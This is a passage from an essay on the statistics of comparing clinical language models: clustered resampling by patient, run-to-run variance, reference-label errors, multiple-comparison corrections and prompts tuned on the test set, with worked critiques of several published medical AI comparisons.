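The bootstrap can account for clusters by drawing patients instead of notes. *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a benchmark of decisions based on patients' records over time, draws as many patients as there are in the test set, with replacement, and keeps all of each patient's cases. It then divides the number of correct answers by the number of cases drawn, which varies between resamples.

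*MedSNIP* (2026), a benchmark for checking medical claims, uses this method for differences in F1. It splits each answer into several snippets, so it resamples whole source entries or whole claims. For these clustered comparisons, it uses percentile intervals instead of BCa intervals, because the usual BCa correction leaves out one item at a time and treats the items as independent. Of its 42 intervals, 17 exclude zero.

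Researchers need to choose the right cluster to resample. *RDMA* (2025), which describes a system that searches health records for rare diseases, resamples whole documents. This accounts for several mentions in one document but not for several documents from one patient. *On the Statistical Significance Testing for Natural Language Processing* (Zhu, 2020) proposes a block bootstrap for cases outside medicine, such as machine translation, where many test sentences come from the same article.

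A large test set can contain few patients. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (Albzour, 2026) tested leukaemia detectors on 1,867 images of blood cells from only 28 people, or about 67 images each. Even an ICC of 0.1 would give a design effect of 7.6, making the images equivalent to about 250 independent ones. Albzour resamples patients for this reason.

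Albzour also shows that having the same patients in both the training and the test data raised the simpler models' area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well they rank cases, by about 0.04. A language model's score could rise in the same way if developers refine its prompt on notes from patients who are also in the test set.

A randomization test should swap all of a patient's answers together. If the three positives that only A finds all come from one patient, there are eight units to swap instead of ten, which makes 256 arrangements. Half of them have a gap of at least 0.08 in either direction, so the p-value rises from 0.27 to 0.50.

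McNemar's test has a clustered version too, which Durkalski and colleagues proposed. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* uses it to compare patients' answers to a series of questions with their relatives' answers. Its statistic is

χ² = (Σ (b − c) / n)² / Σ ((b − c) / n)².

For each patient, b is the number of notes on which only A is right, c is the number on which only B is right, and n is the total number of notes. If the patient with the three copies has no other notes, χ² = 4/8 = 0.5 and the p-value is 0.48, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary test. Dividing by n gives every patient equal weight, however many notes they have.

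None of these methods works well with very few patients. The six-item floor now applies to patients, so a test that swaps whole patients can't reach significance at the 0.05 level unless the models differ on at least six of them. Bootstrap intervals are also too narrow. For a simple average over ten patients with equal numbers of notes, the bootstrap interval is about 18% narrower than the standard small-sample interval. *From Mutation to Medication* also reports a wild bootstrap, which keeps every cluster and randomly flips the sign of each cluster's deviation from the overall result.

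The simplest solution is to label one randomly chosen note per patient. A note from a new patient takes no longer to read than another note from a patient already in the test set, and it adds more information.

### How much answers vary between runs

A language model normally chooses each word at random from a set of likely ones, so it can label the same note differently from one run to the next. Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0, the model should always choose the most likely word, but small differences still occur. *Much Ado about Prompting* explains that computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the calculations, which can change the model's choice between two almost equally likely words.

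*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* defines repeatability as consistency under identical conditions and reproducibility as consistency under different conditions, such as a changed prompt.

In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) gave language models 100 notes from a children's cancer service and asked them to remove details that could identify patients. They ran the best systems five times, with the temperature set to 0 wherever the model allowed it, and scored them on ten of the notes. Repeatability depended heavily on how they used the model. With a single prompt, F1 averaged 0.907 with a standard deviation of 0.002, while a pipeline with several model calls per note had a standard deviation of 0.018. The pipeline scored 0.942 in one run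 and less than the single prompt in the other four, so a researcher with only the 0.942 run would have reported a clear improvement.

Accuracy often varies least between runs when the model only has to copy a simple fact. *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)* describes a system that extracts data from medical reports. Over three runs, its accuracy on patients' sex was identical, and its accuracy on tumour stage had a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points.

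Longer answers can vary more. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked models to support clinical claims with exact quotations. On one measure, GPT-5.4-mini scored 60.3%, 68.8% and 66.7% in three identical runs. *From Mutation to Medication* sampled three answers to each of 730 cases at a temperature of 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 swapped ranks with two GPT models whose scores on one measure were 1.2 and 6.3 points from its own, but pairs more than ten points apart always kept their order.

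Runs with similar overall scores can still differ on individual answers. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, three runs had similar overall scores, but any two disagreed on 3.4% to 4.9% of 408 labels. *All Models are Wrong, Some are Annotated* found that repeated runs of GPT-5.2 gave different labels to about 4.6% of biomedical files. Using a different prompt changed 8% to 9% of labels, and using a different version of the model changed about 11% to 14%.

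A and B disagree on only 2% of notes. Running A twice would show how much of that could be ordinary variation between runs.

### Why five runs do not turn 25 positives into 125

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of variance. Data variance comes from which items happen to be in the test set, and prediction variance comes from the model giving different answers to the same item. Averaging K runs reduces only the prediction variance:

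variance = data variance + prediction variance / K.

More runs give a better picture of how a model handles these 25 positives, but they say nothing about other patients.

*Estimating LVEF from ECG with GPT-4o Fine-Tuned Vision* (Engelstein, Ramon-Gonen and colleagues, 2025) appears to have overlooked this. The study used a version of GPT-4o to look for severely weakened hearts in electrocardiogram images from 202 patients, 24 of them positive. The F1 scores in four runs were 46.8%, 48.0%, 44.7% and 45.9%. The paper gives an average of 46.4%, with a 95% interval from 39% to 53%.

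With 24 positives, the formula for the variance of F1 gives an interval from 32% to 60%, much wider than the published one. The published interval is what the formula gives for four times as many patients. The standard deviation between runs was 1.4 points, while the standard error from a single run is about 7 points, so even unlimited runs would narrow the correct interval by only about 2%.

Repeated runs can help more when two models are compared, because pairing cancels part of the data variance but the two models' run-to-run variation adds up. Suppose A and B each change their answer on five of the 500 notes (1%) when run again. For accuracy, each model's prediction variance is half that rate, or 0.5% per note. The two add up to 1%, which is half the total variance of about 2%.

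If the same is true of F1, averaging five runs of each model would cut the variance of the gap by 40%. The 25 positives would then give about as much precision as 42 positives with one run, and unlimited runs would raise that to only 50. If the gap stayed at 0.08, the p-value with five runs would be 0.09. Treating the runs as 125 separate positives would give 0.004.

Wang found that prediction variance usually exceeds data variance when similar models are compared on general benchmarks at temperatures from 0.7 to 1. At a temperature of 0.2, data variance was larger on one coding benchmark. These results are for answers scored as right or wrong, and Wang did not test F1 or allow for clusters. Repeated runs probably help less for short clinical labels at a temperature of 0.

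### Averaging runs before testing

Researchers should average repeated runs within each note. If A flags a positive note in four runs out of five, that note counts as 0.8 of a true positive and 0.2 of a false negative. A negative note that A flags in one run out of five counts as 0.2 of a false positive. Adding up these fractions gives the counts for an F1 score, and each note still counts as one observation in the delta method or the bootstrap. A randomization test swaps all the runs for a note together.

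In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) followed this approach for the share of answers that match clinical guidance. They ran each model five times on 3,200 patient scenarios, averaged the five results for each scenario, and then resampled the scenarios.

Taking a majority vote over five runs creates a new system, which may score higher or lower than a typical single run. It makes sense only if the hospital would use the vote too. *A systematic workflow for utilizing and evaluating large language models*, a study of health policy texts, reports the run with the median F1 out of three. Reporting the median run is better than reporting the best one, but it uses less of the data than averaging all three.

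A paired test on a single run of each model is still valid if the random changes on different notes are independent, because the spread across notes already includes them. The test does not account for changes that affect many notes at once, such as a new prompt. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites earlier work in which performance varied by up to 45% between prompts with the same meaning. A significant lead for A with one prompt may therefore not hold with another, so a general claim about the models requires testing several prompts.

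Training has a similar effect. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, trained the same neural network 100,000 times on each of seven text-labelling tasks, changing only the random numbers used in training. They split the results into two groups and compared pairs of networks with a bootstrap test. Depending on the task, 11% to 34% of the pairs had significantly different F1 scores.

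Some of the trained networks really were better than others, even though the same method produced them all, so Reimers and Gurevych do not blame the test. If a hospital fine-tunes a language model once, a significant result can support using that particular model, but it can't show that the training method is better.

Testing the method requires several training runs, and a handful may not be enough. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) compares methods over three training runs each by randomly flipping the signs of the three differences. Only eight sign combinations exist, so the exact p-value can't be lower than 0.25. The test set also stays fixed, so the test covers variation in training but not in the choice of items.

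### When the reference labels are wrong

Labelling errors distort results most when positives are rare. If readers wrongly mark 1% of the negative notes as positive, they add about five false positives to the 25 true positives in the reference labels. A perfect model would then appear to miss five positives, and its F1 would be 0.91.

A single wrong label can also halve or greatly increase the gap between A and B:

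| Change to one label | F1 of A | F1 of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Positive only A finds becomes negative | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Negative only B flags becomes positive | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Positive only B finds becomes negative | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Negative only A flags becomes positive | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Positive both miss becomes negative | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.08 |

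Correcting one label in B's favour raises the p-value of the paired F1 test from 0.19 to about 0.5, and correcting two removes the F1 gap. Wrong labels on notes where the models agree change both F1 scores but hardly affect the gap.

A sensitivity analysis measures how much a result depends on assumptions like these. The simplest version counts how many labels would have to be wrong for the lead to disappear. For A and B, the answer is two. A fuller version gives each label a chance of being wrong, changes labels at random many times, and recalculates the gap each time. If each of the ten discordant notes had a 10% chance of a wrong label, A's lead would disappear or reverse about 12% of the time.

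Palacios and colleagues found that correcting labels could change which prompt looked best. On the original labels, a prompt that listed the standard types of identifying detail had an F1 of 0.918. A longer prompt, which also described the hospital's abbreviations and building names and warned against removing too much, had an F1 of 0.893. But the models had flagged 414 details that the human readers had not marked. An expert checked 49 of these and found that all of them were identifying.

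The team then relabelled the ten notes with the most disagreement, which added 227 details to the 1,531 already marked. On those notes, the standard prompt's recall fell from 0.972 to 0.847, and the longer prompt performed better.

Palacios and colleagues point out that this check was biased, because they chose the notes where the models and the labels disagreed most, and the models' output had suggested what to look for. Details that both the readers and the models had missed would have stayed unmarked. The new labels are therefore good evidence that the old ones were incomplete, but a poor basis for estimating how well the models perform on all 100 notes.

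To compare A and B fairly, a reviewer should recheck all ten discordant notes without knowing which model gave which answer. Rechecking only A's apparent mistakes could correct labels in A's favour but never in B's.

Double annotation, in which two readers label every note independently and a third settles disagreements, catches more errors. It also shows how consistent the labels are. However, the percentage of notes on which the readers agree is misleading when positives are rare. Suppose each reader marks 25 of the 500 notes as positive, and both mark 18 of the same notes. They agree on 97.2% of notes, but the F1 of one reader measured against the other is only 0.72, the same as model B's score. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, is 0.71.

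A second reading of all 500 notes would take another 125 to 167 hours at the pace given earlier. A quicker plan is to reread only the notes that are labelled positive or flagged by either model. In the example that is 34 notes, or about 9 to 11 hours. Rereading a random sample of the other 466 would give a rough estimate of how many positives the first reading and both models missed.

### Rare labels in a macro-averaged F1

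Many clinical studies test models on several conditions and report the macro-averaged F1, which gives each condition equal weight. *Classifying Cancer Stage with Open-Source Clinical Large Language Models* (2024) uses it because performance on rare stages matters as much as performance on common ones. But a few patients with a rare condition can greatly affect the average.

Suppose a study covers ten conditions, and one has only five positives. A model that finds three of them and raises one false alarm has an F1 of 0.67 on that condition. Finding a fourth would raise that F1 to 0.80 and the average F1 across the ten conditions by 0.013. For a condition with 192 positives and an F1 of about 0.80, finding one more would raise the average by only 0.0003. A single note about the rare condition could therefore decide which of two models ranks higher when their averages are 0.01 apart.

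The condition with five positives contributes about 69% of the variance of the average F1 if the other nine conditions have 100 positives each, every F1 is 0.80, and the scores vary independently.

Pooling the counts into a micro-averaged F1 reduces this instability, but common labels then dominate the score. In the study by Palacios and colleagues, 72% of the identifying details were dates. Stanford's TiDE system found 76% of all details but only 16% of a group of less common identifiers, such as pager codes.

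Labels from the same note are also related, so 380 notes with 29 labels each are not 11,000 independent observations. A bootstrap for the macro-averaged gap should therefore draw whole patients and keep all their labels together. Papers should also list the F1 and the number of positives for each condition. Researchers can leave conditions with too few positives out of the average and report them separately, as long as they set the minimum number before seeing the results.

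## Small gaps in published medical comparisons

The calculations for models A and B assume that researchers chose the two models before seeing any scores. In published comparisons, they rarely do. They test five, ten or 46 models, often with several prompts each, and then write about the one that scored highest. Part of any top score is luck, and that part is usually larger when more models are tested.

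### The best of ten equal models

Suppose ten models all have a true F1 of 0.80 and label the same 500 notes with 25 positives. Each score has a standard error of 0.062, and any two scores have a correlation of 0.59, as for A and B. The error the models share moves all ten scores together, so it does not change their ranking. The remaining error is independent for each model, with a standard deviation of 0.062 × √(1 − 0.59), or 0.040. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring model should therefore score about 0.86, which is 0.06 above its true value.

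| Equally good models tested | Winner's expected excess, 25 positives | Winner's expected excess, 100 positives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 46 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

With ten models and 25 positives, the top model leads the second by 0.02 on average and the last by 0.12. A gap of 0.12 would be significant in a single paired test. The usual confidence interval around the top model's score doesn't help, because it is centred on the inflated score.

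The excess is smaller when one model is much better than the rest, because it would have won without luck. It is largest when the leading models are close, which is also when readers most want to know the best one.

### Correcting for 45 comparisons

Ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten are equally good, testing every pair at the 0.05 level gives 2.25 false rejections on average. These tend to cluster, because one lucky model beats several others at once, but the chance of at least one false rejection is still about 63%.

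The Bonferroni correction divides the significance cut-off by the number of tests. For 45 tests, the cut-off becomes 0.0011, and the gap between two models like A and B would have to reach 0.20 instead of 0.12 to be significant. Detecting a true gap of 0.08 with 80% power would take about 250 positives instead of 116.

Sture Holm published a better version of the Bonferroni correction in 1979. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its cut-off and treats that one and all larger ones as non-significant. Like Bonferroni's method, it keeps the chance of even one false rejection at or below 5%, however the tests are related. It never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni's, so there is no reason to prefer the plain Bonferroni correction for p-values.

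The Benjamini-Hochberg method, from 1995, limits a less strict error rate, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. With m tests, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, then rejects the hypotheses with the k smallest p-values. The limit is guaranteed for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. Comparisons that share a model don't strictly meet these conditions, but the method usually still limits the rate well in practice.

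To see the difference, suppose researchers planned to compare model A with five rivals, and the p-values were 0.004, 0.012, 0.024, 0.045 and, for model B, 0.19:

| p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.19 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
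| Significant results | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Without correction, four of the five would be significant. Holm's method suits a paper whose main claim is that one model beats the others, because a single false rejection would invalidate that claim. Benjamini-Hochberg is better suited to screening, such as choosing which of 29 conditions to examine further.

On a small test set, correcting for multiple tests can make a significant result impossible. An exact McNemar or randomization test needs at least six discordant notes to reach 0.05, and at least eleven to reach 0.0011, the threshold after correcting for 45 tests. A and B disagree on ten, so no split between them could be significant after the correction. It is better to choose one or two comparisons in advance and test only those. For example, finding out whether a new model beats the one already in use takes one test.

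Corrections of this kind change which gaps count as significant, but not the size of the gaps or the winner's score. The score therefore stays too high until someone tests the winner on new notes.

### Prompts and thresholds tuned on the test set

Each prompt that researchers try on the test set is another candidate for the best score. Scores from two prompts for the same model are usually more strongly correlated than scores from two models. With 25 positives and a correlation of 0.80, the best of ten equally good prompts would score about 0.04 too high. If the developers of model A try ten prompts and run model B once with a standard prompt, A has an expected advantage of about 0.04, half the gap in the example.

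The same thing happens with thresholds. Some systems give a probability for each note, and researchers choose the threshold above which a note counts as positive. If they choose the one that gives the highest F1 on the test set, they fit it to those 25 positives, and the score on new notes will tend to be lower.

Rewriting a prompt to fix particular mistakes can add more bias than choosing among ready-made prompts, since the new wording may fit the notes used for scoring. De Jesus and colleagues reviewed where the models disagreed with the human labels on their Portuguese notes, revised both the prompts and the labels, and repeated the process. All the models shared one prompt template, which is fairer than tuning a prompt for one of them. But the published scores come from the material that guided the revisions, so they probably overstate performance on new patients.

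The study then used the best-scoring model for each variable to process the hospital's full database. For 12 of the 28 variables, the best model's balanced accuracy was no more than 0.02 above the second-best model's. For a variable with the minimum of 20 positives, correctly identifying one more positive patient raises balanced accuracy by 0.025, so the second-best model could have scored highest for many of these variables.

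*Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* has a larger gap and enough detail to test it. The study scored an original and a revised prompt on the same 1,067 notes from its Hopkins cohort, of which 48 were positive. The published percentages give these approximate counts:

| | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positives found (of 48) | 46 | 45 |
| False alarms | 69 | 41 |
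| Precision | 40% | 52% |
| F1 score | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The two prompts' F1 scores differ by about 0.11. The overlap between their answers is unknown, but the paired F1 test can be run for every possible overlap, as with A and B. The p-value is about 0.04 with the least favourable overlap and rounding, and far below 0.001 with the largest overlap. The answers probably overlap a lot because both prompts were used with the same model, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of notes.

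The test assumes, however, that the revised prompt was written before anyone saw these notes. If the researchers wrote it after reading the original prompt's false alarms in the same cohort, some of the 28 false alarms may have disappeared because the new wording fits those notes. A p-value calculated on these notes can't distinguish this from a real improvement, but testing both prompts on another few hundred notes could. Research assistants in this study needed only 2.5 minutes per note.

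*Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text* chose the best prompt for each language model on a development set, then scored the models on a separate test set. The best prompt varied considerably from model to model, so a single shared prompt would have put some of them at a disadvantage. Tuning every model equally avoids this, and using separate data for the tuning avoids inflating the test scores.

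### How often medical imaging papers overstate a lead

The most thorough count of weak claims is in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025), which covers 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a selective conference on medical image computing. Of these, 126 were about classification, such as deciding whether a scan shows a disease, and 221 were about segmentation, which means outlining an organ or a tumour. Two researchers independently extracted the data from each paper.

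More than 80% of the papers claimed that their method outperformed earlier ones and printed the best result in bold. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers supported the claim with a significance test. In the classification papers, the median accuracy gap between the best method and the runner-up was 0.01 and the median test set had 500 images, so a typical lead was about five images.

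Christodoulou and colleagues then estimated how likely it was that the runner-up was really at least as good as the winner, which they call the probability of a false claim. Their method resembles the Bayesian comparison of A and B with a uniform prior, but it compares accuracy, so it needs just two counts: the images that only the winner got right and those that only the runner-up got right. This probability can't exceed 50%, because the winner is ahead in the data.

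The two counts for A and B are 7 and 3, and the probability is 11%. Christodoulou and colleagues set their threshold at 5%, so they would classify a paper claiming that A beats B as having a high risk of a false claim.

| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with enough data for the estimate | 43 | 131 |
| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% | 25% |

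The 86% is the share of papers (37 of 43) whose published results left more than a 5% chance that the runner-up was as good or better. It doesn't mean that 86% of the claims are false. If the 43 papers were a random sample of similar papers, the 95% interval for the share would run from 73% to 93%. The 43 papers may not be typical, since the estimate left out papers that gave no accuracy, no test set size or no separate test set.

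Almost no paper reports how often two models are both right, so Christodoulou and colleagues had to assume a figure. They ran five types of model on 12 imaging tasks and found that two models were both right on a median of 67% of images. They applied this figure to every paper, but it is impossibly low for accurate models. Two models with accuracies of 98.0% and 97.2%, like A and B, must both be right on at least 95.2% of items. In such cases the method uses the lowest possible figure, which assumes that the two models are never both wrong on the same item. For A and B, that assumption would raise the probability of a false claim from 11% to 21%.

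This applies whenever the two accuracies total more than 167%, so the individual estimates for accurate models are probably too pessimistic. The broad conclusion is safer, because with a lead of five images out of 500, the probability falls below 5% only if the two models disagree on seven images or fewer. Christodoulou and colleagues also repeated the analysis with overlaps of 47% and 83%, and most classification papers stayed above the 5% threshold.

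Other simplifications make the estimates too optimistic. The formula treats the images as independent, although several may come from one patient. It also does not account for selection, in which researchers test many models on the same images and report the best. Christodoulou and colleagues name this as a major cause of false claims. The 5% threshold is also lenient, because it corresponds roughly to a two-sided p-value of 0.10.

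According to the study's simulations, showing a 0.01 improvement in accuracy would take a test set of about 4,000 images, at least eight times the median size. The study does not directly cover language models or F1, which 41.5% of the classification papers reported. An improvement in F1 on a rare condition would probably be harder to show with the same test set size, because F1 depends on the few positive cases.

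### An audit of medical benchmarks for language models

None of the studies discussed here includes an equivalent count for language models on clinical text. The closest is *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an audit that graded 56 medical benchmarks for language models against 46 criteria, from the choice of data to long-term maintenance. A language model proposed the first scores, and three researchers with experience in clinical informatics reviewed and corrected them.

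One criterion is whether a benchmark's developers use statistical tests to verify their results, but the main findings concern other faults. The most important one for small gaps is contamination, which happens when a model has seen the test items during training. Of the 56 benchmarks, 49 (88%) did nothing to address it. If model A had seen two of the 25 positive notes in training and memorized the answers, its F1 could rise from 0.80 to about 0.85. A significance test would treat those two notes like any others. Private hospital notes are less likely to be contaminated than public benchmarks, which is one advantage of a small local test set.

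Chen and colleagues also judged 37 of the benchmarks (66%) to be insufficiently diverse or representative, so a statistically significant lead on one might not carry over to a particular hospital. The grades involve judgement. The audit also covers how people built the benchmarks rather than how they interpret the scores, so it can't show how many published claims of superiority would fail a significance test.

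### A radiology comparison that comes down to dropped answers

*Detecting temporal clinical change in sequential chest radiography reports* (Erdağı, 2026) tested seven language models with five prompts each. The models had to classify a finding in a patient's chest X-ray report as new, improved, worsened, stable or resolved since the previous report. GPT-4.1 with a few worked examples in its prompt ranked first of the 35 model-prompt combinations, with a macro-averaged F1 of 0.789. The same model without examples scored 0.787.

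The versions with and without examples can't be ranked. When Erdağı resampled the data, the version without examples had the higher average, 0.784 against 0.783, with a 95% interval from 0.70 to 0.86. McNemar's test uses only the items that exactly one version got right, and there was only one.

The interval is surprisingly wide for a test set that the paper describes as 1,500 examples, 415 of them new findings. The scores suggest a much smaller set. GPT-4.1 made 23 errors at 83.69% accuracy, which implies 141 scored examples. It missed 12 new findings at 53.85% recall, so it found 14 of 26. The published interval for that recall, 35% to 72%, also fits 26 positives, whereas 415 would give about 49% to 59%. However, the paper's confusion matrix contains hundreds of cases per class, so its tables evidently don't all cover the same examples.

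The other combinations' error counts point to 28 new findings in total. Erdağı dropped answers of "unknown" before scoring, so GPT-4.1 presumably gave no firm answer on two of them. Counting those two as misses changes the comparison:

| Model and prompt | New findings found | Published recall | Published F1 | Recall on all 28 | F1 on all 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, worked examples | 14 | 53.8% | 0.700 | 50.0% | 0.667 |
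| GPT-4o, worked examples | 14 | 50.0% | 0.667 | 50.0% | 0.667 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, step-by-step checks | 15 | 53.6% | 0.638 | 53.6% | 0.638 |

GPT-4.1, the top-ranked model, did no better than GPT-4o on new findings. Both found 14 with no false alarms. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini found 15 but raised four false alarms. A radiologist who wants to catch new findings has no reason in these results to prefer GPT-4.1.

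Erdağı ran McNemar's test between the winner and five other leading combinations. All five p-values were 1.00, and Erdağı rightly concludes that the leaders are statistically indistinguishable. But Erdağı still writes in the abstract that GPT-4.1 "emerged as the top-performing model", so people who read only the abstract will come away with a ranking that the tests don't support.

Dropped answers also matter in the 46-model comparison by Mukherjee and colleagues. On F1 pooled over all 29 conditions, the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B scored 72.5%, Qwen 2 72B scored 72.4% and the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 72.2%, each with a 95% interval of about ±1.7 points. Seven models scored between 71.5% and 72.5%. At the correlation between A and B, seven equally good models would be spread over about 1.5 points on average, so the order of these seven is almost no evidence of which is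 better.

The models sometimes refused to answer or gave an unusable response, and the main analysis left these out. When Mukherjee and colleagues counted them as mistakes, the score of one older model, Qwen 1 14B, fell from 58.7% to 5.4%, because 65% of its answers were missing. Four models were missing 30% or more of their answers. For the other 42, the median drop was 0.6 points, which is negligible for most purposes but twice the gap between first and third place. The paper concludes that large open-weight models performed on par with or better than the commercial ones. Its results support "on par" well, but they are weak evidence for "better".

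Gaps on very small test sets can be larger but no more convincing. *Natural Language Processing-Based Triage of Superficial Soft Tissue Ultrasound Reports* compared BERT with simpler text classifiers on 40 reports. BERT's macro-averaged F1 was 0.91 (interval 0.75 to 0.97), and a classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.84 (interval 0.61 to 0.96). BERT's accuracy was 0.93 and the other classifier's was 0.86, a difference of about three reports. With a lead of three reports, the exact McNemar p-value cannot be lower than 0.25.

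### A large gap behind a non-significant test

Small gaps in accuracy can also mislead. *AI language model applications for early diagnosis of childhood epilepsy* compared two classifiers on 316 letters about children whose diagnosis was still unclear at their first clinic visit. One was a Naïve Bayes classifier, which uses word frequencies, and the other used sentence embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning from a language model. Their accuracies were 0.74 and 0.72, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.46, so the paper reports no statistically significant difference.

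The published counts tell a different story, once one apparent slip is corrected. As printed, they give 106 positives for one model and 54 for the other, which is impossible on the same letters. If the labels "false positive" and "false negative" are swapped, both add up to 97:

| | Naïve Bayes | Sentence embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Positives found (of 97) | 60 | 31 |
| False alarms (of 219) | 46 | 23 |
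| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| F1 score | 0.59 | 0.41 |

Naïve Bayes found almost twice as many of the positives and raised twice as many false alarms. These differences nearly cancel in accuracy, but the F1 gap is 0.18. The paired F1 test gives a p-value of 0.03 if the models' answers overlap as little as possible and less than 0.001 if they overlap as much as possible. Separate McNemar tests on the positives and the negatives are also significant for any overlap, with Naïve Bayes better on the positives and worse on the negatives.

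The two models are therefore not interchangeable. Naïve Bayes would suit a clinic that wants to miss as few children with epilepsy as possible, although it still missed 37 of the 97. The test set had enough positives to show this difference, and testing recall or F1 instead of accuracy would probably have revealed it.

### Gaps that survive testing

Some published leads are too large for any of these objections to remove. *Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification* tested models on assigning billing codes to radiology reports. An ensemble of five models fine-tuned for the task reached a micro-averaged F1 of 70.3% (interval 67.3% to 73.3%), while GPT-5 with examples in its prompt reached 58.2% (interval 55.1% to 61.2%).

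The standard error of the gap is at most 3.1 points, the sum of the standard errors of the two scores. The gap of 12.2 points is at least 3.9 times that, so the p-value is at most about 0.0001, and the result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 500 comparisons. In the same table, GPT-5 and two Gemini models scored 58.15%, 58.22% and 58.12%, which are too close to rank the three models. GPT-5 scored only 11.0% without examples, so the prompt mattered far more than the choice among these commercial models.

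*Enhancing privacy-preserving deployable large language models for perioperative complication detection* reports intervals for the gaps between scores, on data from a second hospital. The researchers wanted a small model that a hospital could run on its own computers to find complications of surgery. Asking a 4-billion-parameter model about one complication at a time, instead of all 22 at once, raised its F1 by 0.256, with an interval from 0.181 to 0.336. Fine-tuning added another 0.103, with an interval from 0.023 to 0.186. Both intervals exclude zero, but the second is consistent with either a large benefit from fine-tuning or hardly any.

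The same abstract reports that an 8-billion-parameter model "surpassed human experts", with an F1 above 0.70 against their 0.69, but gives no interval for the difference. If this difference is as uncertain as the gain from fine-tuning, it would have to be about 0.08 to be significant. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 would support only the claim that the model did about as well as the experts on this test set.

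A gap can also be statistically significant and still be biased. In *Decoding Complications*, Asperger, Weller and colleagues (2026) used language models to sort free-text entries about complications in the German Stroke Registry. They compared ten models and refined the prompt on 1,000 development entries, then tested two models on 300 others. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 96.5% (interval 94.6% to 98.1%), and Qwen 3.5 27B, run locally, had 90.5% (interval 87.5% to 93.5%). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is significant.

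The weak point of the comparison is its reference labels, which may favour GPT-5.4 over Qwen. Two clinicians first labelled each entry independently, but they could see GPT-5.4's labels when they settled on a final version, and they may have leaned towards those labels where an entry was ambiguous. Asperger and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the result does not establish an unbiased comparison of the two models.

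In their development data, GPT-5.4's score depended on the reference labels. It scored 88.3% against the first set of human labels, and 92.4% on the same entries after a senior doctor had reviewed those labels with model output visible. Some of that rise may come from corrected label errors, but 4.1 points is two thirds of the 6-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Qwen on the held-out entries. The clinicians saved their independent labels for those 300 held-out entries before they saw GPT-5.4's answers, so scoring both models against the saved labels would be a fairer test, and nobody would have to read the entries again.
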